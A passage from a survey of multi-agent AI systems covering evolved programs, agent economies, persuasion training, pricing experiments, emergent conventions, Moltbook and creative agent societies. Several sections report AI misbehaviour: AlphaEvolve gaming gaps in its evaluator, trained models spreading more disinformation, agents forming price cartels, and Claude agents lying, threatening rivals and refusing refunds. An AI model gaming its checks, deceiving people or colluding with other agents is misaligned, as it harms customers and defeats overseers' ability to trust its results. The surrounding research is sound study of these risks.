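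*CytoCoScientist* (2026) describes a later system that uses the tournament only to decide which hypotheses to test first. Its agents compare hypotheses in pairs and use Elo ratings to choose four per round. The system then checks whether existing patient data can test each prediction. If they can, it measures the effect and uses that result, rather than the rating, to judge the hypothesis.

### Programs that evolve

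When the product is a program, ordinary code can often act as the judge. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses this to imitate natural selection. The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluator that runs any version of the program and returns a score. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

1. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
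2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and asks a language model for an improvement.
3. The model writes a change to the parent, often only a few lines long.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. The new program goes into the database, where it may become a parent.

If AlphaEvolve always took the highest-scoring parent, its database would soon fill up with near-copies of one program. To prevent this, it combines ideas from two older methods. One keeps the best program of each of many kinds, and the other lets several populations develop on separate "islands". To save computation, AlphaEvolve can also give new programs easy tests first and drop any program that fails.

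*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains why evolving programs can be better than improving a solution directly. One example is the task of connecting 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. A traditional search would add or remove one line at a time and could easily get stuck. But elegant solutions can often be written as short programs, so a search among programs tends to find them.

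For most of their problems, Georgiev and colleagues evolved programs that search for solutions. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One slow, compute-intensive call to a language model can then start a search through millions of candidates that uses little compute. Programs that make large, rough improvements tend to win early, and programs that make fine adjustments tend to win later.

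AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) that uses 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The textbook method uses 64, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 uses 49. The saving grows with larger matrices because a program can apply the method repeatedly to blocks within blocks. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices involves five levels of blocks, so it takes 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10% fewer.

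Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. Google Cloud reports that a scheduling method from AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and that faster code from the system cut the training time of Gemini, the model behind AlphaEvolve, by 1%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system was later applied to DNA sequencing, where it reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%.

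Here the programs compete, and the models that write them don't interact directly. Mixing models can still help. On one fairly simple problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one. Its price per token was 15 to 30 times lower, so with calls of the same length it would have cost roughly 7 to 15 times less in total. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions. But runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that included a cheap one, perhaps because its weaker suggestions added variety.

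### Setting the contest

An evaluator scores programs only on what it measures, so a program can score well without solving the problem. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited gaps in the evaluator. For example, if a problem requires a function that is never negative, an evaluator might check its value only at certain points. A program can then get a high score with a function that dips below zero between those points.

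Users' advice also influences the result. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve looked for small sets of points with a particular geometric property and found only mediocre ones. When the researchers told it the smallest size known to be possible, without describing a set of that size, it immediately did much better and eventually reached that size.

Georgiev and colleagues usually prepared a problem in a few hours or less, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would steer it to valid solutions. The difference may lie in the problems, since a well-known mathematical conjecture takes little time to write down, while people often notice a missing requirement only when a winning program violates it.

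The rules of selection may matter less as agents improve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system similar in design to AlphaEvolve and reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Some newer systems leave out fixed selection rules. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes one in which a coding agent reads all the earlier attempts and their scores, then decides what to change next.

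One capable agent can apparently choose parent programs and plan variations well, though scores still decide which programs are best. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) compared general-purpose coding agents with fixed procedures. One task was to write a program that schedules jobs passing through a series of machines. The four agents' programs had average gaps of 0.45% to 1.08%, where smaller is better, compared with 1.94% for a fixed procedure called ReEvo. The agents also beat OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, at improving an advanced program for finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

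### Agents that pay one another

A market needs no central judge, because each buyer decides what is worth paying for. A market could also help divide a reward among several agents that contributed to a result, a problem Moonshot sidestepped by training only its orchestrator.

In the 1980s John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, proposed a method called the bucket brigade, after the line of people who pass buckets of water to a fire. In his system, simple rules bid for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the earlier rules that made its action possible, and the rule that acts last receives the reward from outside the system.

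Suppose agent A finds a document, B extracts the figures and C writes a report that earns 50. Each starts with 100 and pays 10% of its wealth to whoever supplied it, with A paying an outside source:

| After | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 report | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 reports | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 reports | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |

The reward moves one agent further back with each report. If this continues, all three agents approach a wealth of 500, at which each receives and pays out 50 per report. Each agent only has to know what its own supplier provides, not how the whole chain works. Since richer agents can bid more, those that contribute to successful reports get to act more often.

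Schmidhuber adapted the method to neural networks in the 1980s, using connection strength as the currency. Zhuge and colleagues' economy of minds would do the same with language models and real money. Each member starts with some dollars and regularly pays rent and taxes. It can earn more from the outside world or by selling services to other members, such as answering a question or moving a robot. Bankrupt members disappear, while wealthy ones can create copies or variants of themselves and give them some of their money. The members write their contracts in ordinary language, and a legal authority, possibly another language model, decides whether a contract is valid and who owes what in a dispute.

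Zhuge and colleagues did not build this economy, and they recommend extensive trials with fake money first. Bankruptcy can remove useful members. Suppose an agent pays $5 in rent per round and has a 1% chance each round of making a discovery worth $1,000. It earns twice its rent in the long run, but if it starts with $200, it can survive only 40 rounds without a discovery, and the chance of making none in that time is 67% (0.99⁴⁰). Such an economy would favour agents with small, steady incomes unless others were willing to lend or invest. Buyers also have to recognise good work, and an agent that can't do a job itself may be unable to tell whether another has done it well.

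### Winning by pleasing the judge

Selection favors whatever the judge rewards, whether or not it is what people wanted. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of a product's real quality and its superficial appeal, which are independent and normally distributed. If both have the same standard deviation, quality accounts on average for half of the winner's lead over an average product. If the standard deviation of appeal is twice that of quality, quality accounts for only a fifth. Collecting more entries raises the winning score but does not change these proportions.

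El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train models on such wins. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, campaign for political candidates and post about the news. In each case, the model wrote two competing messages from a factual source, such as a product description. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of twenty people with different personalities, who each explained what they thought of the messages and picked one. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience would think.

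Training made the models somewhat more persuasive. After training with text feedback, Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of contests against the untrained model, the biggest gain. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
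|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the description did not mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article said at least 78. Llama's posts were the exception. They became more popular and contained less disinformation, so competition for attention does not always make a model less truthful.

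Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. El and Zou's headline figure of 188.6% more disinformation is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen's posts. In their summary, they pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The summary's figures for elections come from different models. Competition may not explain every increase. With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but barely more successful. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change comes from selecting winners.

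El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions by Llama, and the people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), so the simulated audience was not unusually easy to please. Like the simulated customers, these people had no particular reason to check the claims in the descriptions.

Adding another model to look for lies may not solve the problem. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson warns that as long as bad behaviour earns high rewards, training will push models to do it more subtly or to collude in hiding it from the grader. Anderson expects similar trouble in teams whose members earn rewards according to their individual contributions. Agents could claim credit for others' work, or disguise their own so that nobody else can claim it.

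### When rivals stop competing

Competition also fails if the rivals agree not to compete. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 with the Bertrand pricing game, a standard economic model in which sellers of the same product set prices and buyers look for the cheapest. Three to eight agents bought at the same wholesale price, and each had the goal of maximising its own profit.

If sellers meet only once, each has a reason to undercut any price above cost, so the price should fall almost to the wholesale level. If they meet repeatedly, keeping the price up can earn them more. Suppose five sellers buy at 10 and share 100 customers equally at a price of 15, so that each earns 100 per round. A seller that charges 14.99 takes every customer and earns 499, but if the others respond with a price war, nobody earns anything afterwards. Over five rounds, a seller that keeps to 15 earns 500, slightly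 more than it would by undercutting at the start. With eight sellers, each has a smaller share and needs eight rounds to earn 500. Larger groups should therefore find it harder to keep prices up.

Anthropic's agents began to collude almost at once when they were given a private channel. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by using the public board that listed them. Such a board helps customers find the cheapest seller, but it also lets sellers see at once whether a rival has cut its price.

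Matching prices alone do not prove collusion, because sellers with equal costs would also reach the same price after a price war. Anthropic describes the behaviour as collusion but does not say how far above cost the matched prices were. It links the result to the agents' similarity. Agents that reason alike can expect each other to follow the same strategy, so they have less need for an agreement.

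Anderson reports that in Vending-Bench Arena, a more realistic setting where agents run competing vending-machine businesses, Anthropic's Claude models also formed illegal cartels, lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this to training in business tasks and to training meant to help the models resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when it left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training.

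This suggests that developers can train agents not to form cartels, or at least avoid training them to do so, although the result does not show which of the two kinds of training was responsible. Leaving out both kinds may also make agents easier for strangers to cheat. And it might not stop agents from matching prices on a public board, which they can do without lies, threats or agreement.

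## Coordination without a coordinator

Some of the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game settled on the same price without a leader or any way to send messages. Agents can come to act alike in this way if each adjusts to what it sees the others do. A shared behavior is a convention when agents follow it because the others do. Driving on the left is a human example, since driving on the right would work just as well if everyone did it.

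Agents can also act alike without a convention, just because they are similar. The 18 copies of one model, for example, all began with the same part of a game. To watch a convention form, researchers need to give agents a choice between equally good options.

### The naming game

The naming game offers such a choice. It grew out of the computer scientist Luc Steels's work in the 1990s on how agents could develop a shared vocabulary. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of language models play it, and *Science Advances* published the study in 2025. The game repeats five steps:

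1. The harness picks two agents at random.
2. It shows each of them a list of letters in random order, along with a record of that agent's last five meetings: what it chose, what its partner chose, whether they matched and how many points it earned.
3. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. The harness adds the result to both records and picks another pair.

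The prompt describes a game with one other player and never mentions a group. No agent earns anything for agreement beyond its own meetings.

Groups of 24 agents running Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with ten letters to choose from, all agreed on one letter by about round 15. Each round has enough meetings for every agent to take part at least once on average. Groups running Llama 2, the weakest of the four models, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement in a similar number of rounds, and so did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

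To see how this happens, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. In their second meeting, agents running Llama 3.1 repeated their letter 99.4% of the time if it had just matched their partner's, and switched 97.3% of the time if it had not. These two habits alone would not produce agreement. If an agent that says Q meets one that says M and both switch, they swap letters and the group stays as divided as before. The balance shifts only when one switches and the other does not. In a small group, these chance shifts can add up until one letter takes over.

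### A bias that no single agent has

Every model's groups favoured some letters over others, even when a single agent with an empty record showed no significant preference. If the letters were equivalent, each should have won about equally often.

The preference came from the agents' histories, so a test of one agent with no history cannot detect it. In its first meeting, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. But an agent that had matched on Q and then met one that chose M switched 93.6% of the time, while an agent that had matched on M and then met one that chose Q switched only 84.1% of the time. When two such agents meet, M therefore gains an average of about one supporter for every ten meetings. By the third meeting, agents were choosing M 56.3% of the time.

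A small preference matters more in a large group. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible history. They then used these probabilities to simulate groups too large to run with the models themselves. Chance early choices could lead a small group to agree on either word, but their effect averaged out in large groups, which always settled on the favoured word if they agreed at all. The group size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

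The direction of the preference was also hard to predict. Single agents had nearly identical tendencies across the four models when choosing between "her" and "his", but groups running Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups running GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". A developer who gets mixed results with twenty agents could therefore get the same result every time with ten thousand.

### How many agents can overturn a convention

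Once a group had agreed on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other one. If there were enough of these agents, the whole group switched to that letter, but otherwise the group ended up in a mixed state.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varied widely between models. In Llama 3 groups, 2% was enough to overturn the less favoured letter, which is one agent in a group of 48. In Llama 2 groups it could take 67%. Llama 3.1 groups sometimes abandoned the less favoured letter with no committed agents at all. Experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%, and theoretical estimates range from 10% to 40%. Given the variation among language models, a threshold measured in one is a poor guide to another.

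### Whether the models already knew the game

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025), two sociologists argued that the agents might only be repeating what their training data contained about such games. When they showed the rules to 14 models, most identified a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. Many also predicted that the players would end up agreeing. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the game's code makes agents keep the last word they matched on, which helps that word spread.

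Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that this rule is a standard part of the game and can even hinder wider agreement, because different pairs may keep using different words. They also asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and every model answered "one player" every time.

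The critics are probably right that the models know the basic strategy. This would explain why an agent repeats a winning letter, but not why groups favour M over Q or why a few stubborn agents can overturn an agreement. The bias and tipping points are therefore better evidence of a group effect than the agreement itself.

### A thousand agents and two letters

Agents in the naming game see only their own meetings. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia instead showed each agent the whole group's choices.

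At the start, half of the agents support the letter k and half support z. The harness picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents and their letters, and prompts it to say which letter it wants to support. The agent has no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree. The harness repeats this with other agents until everyone agrees or time runs out. It also randomly swaps the two labels during the run to cancel out any preference for one letter.

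Let m be the difference between the shares that support the two options, so that m is 0.2 when 60% support the first and 40% the second. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chooses the first option closely followed one formula:

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If 60% of agents support the first option, an agent chooses it 55% of the time when β is 0.5, 60% when β is 1, and 82% when β is 3.75. A majority therefore shrinks when β is below 1 and grows when β is above 1.

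Physicists use the same formula for a simple model of a magnet, the Curie–Weiss model. Each atom points up or down and tends to line up with the average of the others, while heat flips atoms at random. The majority force β corresponds to the inverse of temperature, so agents with a low β never agree for the same mathematical reason that a hot magnet loses its magnetism.

A group can have a lasting majority without reaching full agreement. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other option with probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents will have about N·e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number falls below one only if β is greater than ½ log N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

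For most models, β also fell as the group grew, which limited how large a group could agree in a reasonable time. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never agreed, even in groups of 50. De Marzo and colleagues also took a group of 150 Llama 3 agents and split it each time it failed to agree, which over ten rounds produced smaller groups that held together.

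They compare these limits with the 150 to 300 people in the largest informal human groups, but the comparison overstates the agents' ability to coordinate, because each agent received a complete and accurate list of everyone's choices, which no member of a village has.

Researchers disagree about why β declines. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the decline to reading errors, because agents recognised a large majority in a list of any length but missed a slim one more often as the list grew. De Marzo and colleagues had found that the models could count items in long lists about equally well, and concluded that the social setting of the prompt mattered. If reading is the problem, a harness that gave agents the totals might raise the limit but would not remove it, because the threshold for full agreement keeps rising with N. At a constant β of 3.75, the limit would be about 1,800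 agents.

All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, but the formula also fits newer ones. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) extended it to meaningful options by adding the model's own preference, h, to m. Groups running Google's Gemma 3 27B always came to favour renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever the starting majority. On some other questions, a large enough starting majority could keep a group on the side it would otherwise have rejected.

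### Texts that outlive their authors

Agents can also coordinate by responding to what others leave behind, as ants do when they follow one another's scent trails. Biologists call this stigmergy. *TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a simulated world designed to study it. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid, where they must find food to keep up their energy. They can give energy to a neighbour or steal it, send messages to agents nearby, and produce offspring that inherit their personality with small changes. No agent lives longer than 100 time steps, but a run can last 3,000.

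An agent can also write a text and leave it on the grid. Others that come to the same square can read it, change it, carry it off or destroy it. Because an agent's own memory is only a short note to itself, these texts are the main way for knowledge to survive its author. A Claude model sorted them into four kinds:

| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Reports a fact or greets others | "Food is at (6,6)." |
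| Procedure | Sets out a plan or divides a task | A scheme that spreads agents over four zones to avoid crowding |
| Institution | Provides a shared tool that others extend | A "Collaboration Wiki" with a list of contributors |
| Rules and ideology | States how agents ought to behave | "All beings must report to (0,6)." |

The last kind was the rarest. In one run, an agent left the order in the table at step 2,603. Texts calling for independence began to appear about 60 steps later, and one read "Mandates are outdated". At step 2,790, another text contained a threat to destroy unauthorised collaboration.

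*TerraLingua* concludes that the rare texts about rules and institutions had a disproportionate influence on behaviour. The example shows agents answering one text with another, but not whether anyone went to (0,6). The best evidence about texts in general comes from runs in which agents could write texts but not read them. Groups in those runs divided labour less and had less collective memory, and few of their texts built on earlier ones. However, these runs hid every kind of text. Hiding only the texts about rules and institutions would show how much those mattered.

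The Claude model even found cultural norms most often in the groups that could not read texts, so messages alone were enough to spread them. Those groups also lasted longer, averaging 2,251 steps compared with 1,671 in the standard world. *TerraLingua* suggests that their norms were less durable, but the number of norms does not show how long each lasted.

On average, 41% of the agents in a text's own community read it, compared with 6% of outsiders. This gap is also weaker evidence of the texts' influence than it looks, because the researchers defined communities partly by who met and who exchanged texts, and an agent has to stand on a text's square to read it. Neighbours would tend to read the same texts even if the texts had no effect on them.

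### From a simulated town to Moltbook

The best-known predecessor of such worlds is *Generative Agents*, which Park and colleagues at Stanford University published in 2023. Its 25 agents lived in a simulated town, remembered what they had seen and planned their days. The researchers gave one agent the idea of a Valentine's Day party, and the agents spread the invitations and turned up without further direction.

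Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened in late January 2026, let agents interact outside the laboratory. Most of its members run on OpenClaw, a program that people install on their own computers. According to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), 175,036 agents had posted or commented there by 29 March. News outlets around the world reported on posts in which agents discussed their own consciousness or founded a religion about crustaceans.

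Moltbook resembles a human forum in its overall statistics. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that a few posts attracted most of the attention and that interest faded over time, as it does on human forums. But the conversations had little back-and-forth. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.3 million posts from the site's first 40 days. In 91.4% of cases, the author never returned to the discussion. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22 to 60% on human platforms, and 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their own profile.

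People steer Moltbook's agents in several ways. Owners write the files that set their agents' personalities, beliefs and posting rules (*When Agents Talk*, 2026), and can also tell them what to post. For a time, a security hole let anyone post as any agent. Wiz, a security company, found that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have, an average of about 88 each.

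Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure direct prompting from the timing of posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a fixed schedule, so Li reasoned that regular posts come from the agent and irregular ones from human intervention. Li's score is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4, 5 and 4 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give more than 1. Among 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, 54.8% scored above 1, which Li counts as human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral stories Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

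These percentages are rough because an agent that wakes on schedule but posts only when it finds something to say will also post irregularly, and a person can schedule propaganda every four hours. After a 44-hour shutdown that required owners to log their agents in again, 87.7% of the authors who posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. This supports a link between irregular timing and attentive owners, but doesn't show that the owners write the posts. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* concludes that nobody can determine whether a particular agent is autonomous. We can be fairly confident that people were involved in the most famous episodes, but much less confident in any estimate of their involvement in the rest.

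Moltbook's operators also steered every agent at once, through a checklist that OpenClaw agents regularly download from the site and carry out. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts fell by half when the operators redesigned the checklist in March. Agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became a step in the checklist. Much of the apparently spontaneous order on Moltbook therefore comes from this shared checklist.

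### When no convention forms

In all these cases, agents do well enough by copying one another. Sharing a limited resource is harder because they have to take turns. Anthropic asked agents to get work through a queue with limited capacity, but gave them no way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

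Each agent had a reason to ask often, since a slower one might lose its place. But when they all do this, they flood the queue and none of them gains. One such program sends 108,000 requests an hour, so 22 of them would send 2.4 million in about an hour. Anthropic does not report how many agents took part or how many jobs the queue could have handled, so we can tell that a great deal of effort was wasted, but not how much work was lost.

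Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on a protocol, and notes that its success would depend on their prompts and their willingness to cooperate. The behaviour of agents on Moltbook is a reason to prefer enforced limits, because they ignored soft advice but changed their behaviour at once when the number of posts they could make was restricted. A queue that refused an agent's second request within a minute would not require the agents to agree on a protocol.

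### Agreement without understanding

The players in the naming game built a group-wide convention even though their models represented the game as having only two players, so they could agree without any representation of what they were agreeing on as a group. De Marzo's agents did not remember their own previous choice. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show a basic ingredient, "not that agents can already work together on complex tasks". Following the majority is harmless when the options are meaningless, but a group has to avoid it in Anthropic's hidden-profile task, where most agents start out favouring the wrong option.

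It is becoming practically important to know whether such experiments can predict what deployed agents will do. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, with no visible effect on Moltbook's activity, according to *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026). In October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company wants billions of its Muse agents to work together in one network, according to *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026).

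Simulations are good at revealing mechanisms, such as a bias that only appears after several meetings, but their numerical results generalise poorly, even to other simulations. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) measured how far an agent moves its opinion when one neighbour's opinion changes, which is a natural way to predict whether a group will converge. The prediction ranked the simulated societies in the wrong order. Agents responded differently to a group that already agreed, so only a test that used the whole group's opinions gave the right answer.

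Deployed agents will also interact with people. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), groups of people and agents played a game in which they had to find shared descriptions. When agents made up 12.5% of a group, they adapted to the people's language, and agreement was 8% stronger than in groups of people alone. At intermediate shares, neither side fully adapted and agreement weakened. At 75%, agreement recovered, but the people were adopting the agents' language.

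## Societies that make stories, images and films

Following the same rules helps agents share a queue, but when agents write stories that are too alike, readers find little new after the first. Stories, images and films also have no correct answer that a test or a majority vote could find, so a society that makes them needs another way to decide what is worth keeping.

### Curious agents

Researchers in computational creativity, the field that studies how programs can make art, built such societies long before today's language models. In *The Digital Clockwork Muse* (2001), Rob Saunders and John Gero described a group of agents that look for interesting pictures. Each agent breeds abstract images by making small random changes to the formulas that draw them. It compares each image with a compact record of those it has already seen, and measures the image's novelty as its distance from the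 closest match. An agent that finds an image interesting enough sends it to others, and they reward the sender if they find it interesting too.

The agents prefer moderate novelty. Saunders and Gero took this idea from psychology: people tend to be bored by what they know well and put off by what they can't relate to anything they know. The preference also has a practical use. Random noise is always new, so an agent that wanted as much novelty as possible would collect nothing but noise. In the model, interest is a reward that rises with novelty, minus a penalty that starts to rise later. With invented numbers, the interest of an image with novelty n might be

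1/(1 + e^(−(n − 3))) − 1/(1 + e^(−(n − 7)))

This is about 0.05 when n is 0, 0.76 when n is 5, and 0.05 again when n is 10. Raising the 3 and the 7 makes an agent prefer more novel images. Novelty depends on what an agent has already seen. An agent that has seen many similar images loses interest in them and looks for different ones, so styles keep changing without anyone telling the agents to do so.

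Agents with different tastes form cliques. If half the group is cautious and half is adventurous, the cautious agents find the adventurous agents' images too strange, and the adventurous agents find the cautious agents' images boring. Images and rewards then circulate mainly within each half. This deepens the split, because members of a clique have seen the same images and judge novelty against them. An agent much more adventurous than all the others earns no rewards, however inventive its images are.

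Saunders and Gero's agents had different experiences, and the researchers could give them different tastes. Copies of one language model have different experiences and tastes only if a developer supplies them.

### Writing fiction

Societies that write stories also have a long history. *A guided journey through non-interactive automatic story generation* (Botelho, 2021) describes "emergent" systems, in which each character is an agent and the story is whatever happens when they interact. Characters who behave sensibly don't necessarily produce a good plot, so some of these systems added a director with a view of the whole story. One was the Virtual Storyteller, which used hand-written rules and a store of earlier cases.

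*Agents' Room* (Huot, Amplayo and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the work by task among nine agents running Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. One request was for a story of about 2,500 words about a food truck owner who comes home to find a ghost who wants to give her business advice. Four planning agents first develop the central conflict, the characters, the setting and the plot, with one agent for each. They add their notes to a shared scratchpad, so the plot agent can read what the conflict agent decided. Five writing agents then write one part each, from the opening to the resolution. The finished story is these five texts in order, and no agent revises the whole.

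Huot and colleagues collected 9,900 comparisons between pairs of stories from people who were writers or had degrees in related subjects. They preferred stories from the versions with writing agents to those the same model wrote in one go, but liked stories by human writers best. The planning agents seem to have mattered less than the writing agents, because a version with no planners was one of the two best, while versions with planners and a single writer did not do well.

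Length may explain some of the group's advantage. The nine agents wrote about 3,000 words per story, compared with 1,200 for one model and 1,400 for people. They also reused three-word phrases much more often. Huot and colleagues found that judges chose the longer story only 51% of the time. But judges could still have preferred longer stories, because that average combines opposite results. The agents' stories beat the single model's shorter ones but lost to the human stories, which were also shorter.

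A newer system, MAGNET, goes back to character agents. Ho, Aluru and colleagues (2026), in *From Personas to Plot*, start it with a set of characters and a goal for the story. It then repeats four steps:

1. Each character agent reads its own description, the current goal and the recent story, and proposes an action.
2. A critic sends back any action that is vague, repetitive or out of character.
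3. A narrator running Claude Opus 4.7 chooses the actions that suit the scene and writes the next paragraph.
4. The harness records the consequences of the chosen actions in a shared list of facts.

In one story, a character called Lucia is hiding a letter, which the list records as "holding_back_evidence = true". When she reveals the letter, the entry changes to false and a new one records that she has disclosed it. The letter is then less likely to appear as a secret in later paragraphs. The characters' actions became repetitive after about 15 steps, so the system replaces any goal that has gone unmet for that long. It also moves the story into a new area every 40 steps, such as from a conflict at work to one in the family.

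Two smaller models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as editors. They listed faults in the whole story and in randomly chosen sections and sentences, and gave scores out of 100. The table compares MAGNET with Opus 4.7 writing alone, with results averaged over five stories of each length.

| Measure | Length | One model | MAGNET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults listed | 20 pages | 208.0 | 84.0 |
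| | 100 pages | 200.7 | 86.4 |
| Average score | 20 pages | 76.8 | 82.6 |
| | 100 pages | 71.0 | 79.6 |
| Score for the whole story | 20 pages | 87.1 | 86.2 |
| | 100 pages | 81.5 | 80.0 |

MAGNET's stories had fewer than half as many faults as the single model's, mostly because the editors found less to criticise in individual sections. As whole stories, they scored about the same. The single model wrote its story in one pass, whereas MAGNET used a critic and many calls to several models, which cost about $6 for 20 pages and $30 for 100. When Ho and colleagues removed the critic, the list of facts or the changing goals, faults in the shorter stories rose to between 109 and 120. All three parts therefore helped, but a single agent could also keep a list of facts and revise its own drafts. A comparison with such an agent would show how much the separate characters contribute.

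### Making images and films

A common design for making images is a loop of planner, painter and critic. One example is T2I-Copilot, by Chen and colleagues (2025). If someone asks for a picture of a bat on a table, the planner works out whether they mean the animal or the baseball bat, and writes a full brief. A second agent chooses a suitable image generator and prompts it. The critic then looks at the picture, which the fifty critics in Zhuge and colleagues' society did not do. It scores the picture's appearance and how well it matches the request, and can send it back with comments.

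On a standard set of prompts, T2I-Copilot scored about 9% higher than FLUX.1-dev, an openly available image generator, used alone. Another AI model produced the scores by estimating how likely each picture was to show what the prompt described. This is good evidence that the loop follows instructions better, but the score doesn't measure whether the pictures are more original or more pleasing to people.

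FilmAgent, by Xu and colleagues (2025), imitates a film crew. A director agent turns a one-line idea into characters and an outline. A screenwriter agent adds dialogue, positions and movements, then revises them after comments from the director and agents that play the actors. Cinematographer agents choose the camera for each shot, and software renders the film on ready-made 3D sets. People gave films made from 15 ideas an average rating of 3.98 out of 5. A crew running GPT-4o did better than a single agent running o1, a stronger reasoning model.

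Ready-made sets make it easy to keep a character's face the same from one shot to the next, but they limit what a film can show. AniMaker, another system from 2025, uses a video generator instead. A director agent writes a storyboard, a photography agent makes several versions of each clip, a reviewer picks among them, and a final agent edits the clips together and adds a voice. The reviewer considers each clip alongside the ones before and after it, because a clip that looks good alone may be inconsistent with them. AniMaker's developers measured quality mainly with automatic scores, including one they had designed for the reviewer. AniMaker should be expected to do well on that score, because the reviewer uses it to select clips.

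### Measuring quality and novelty

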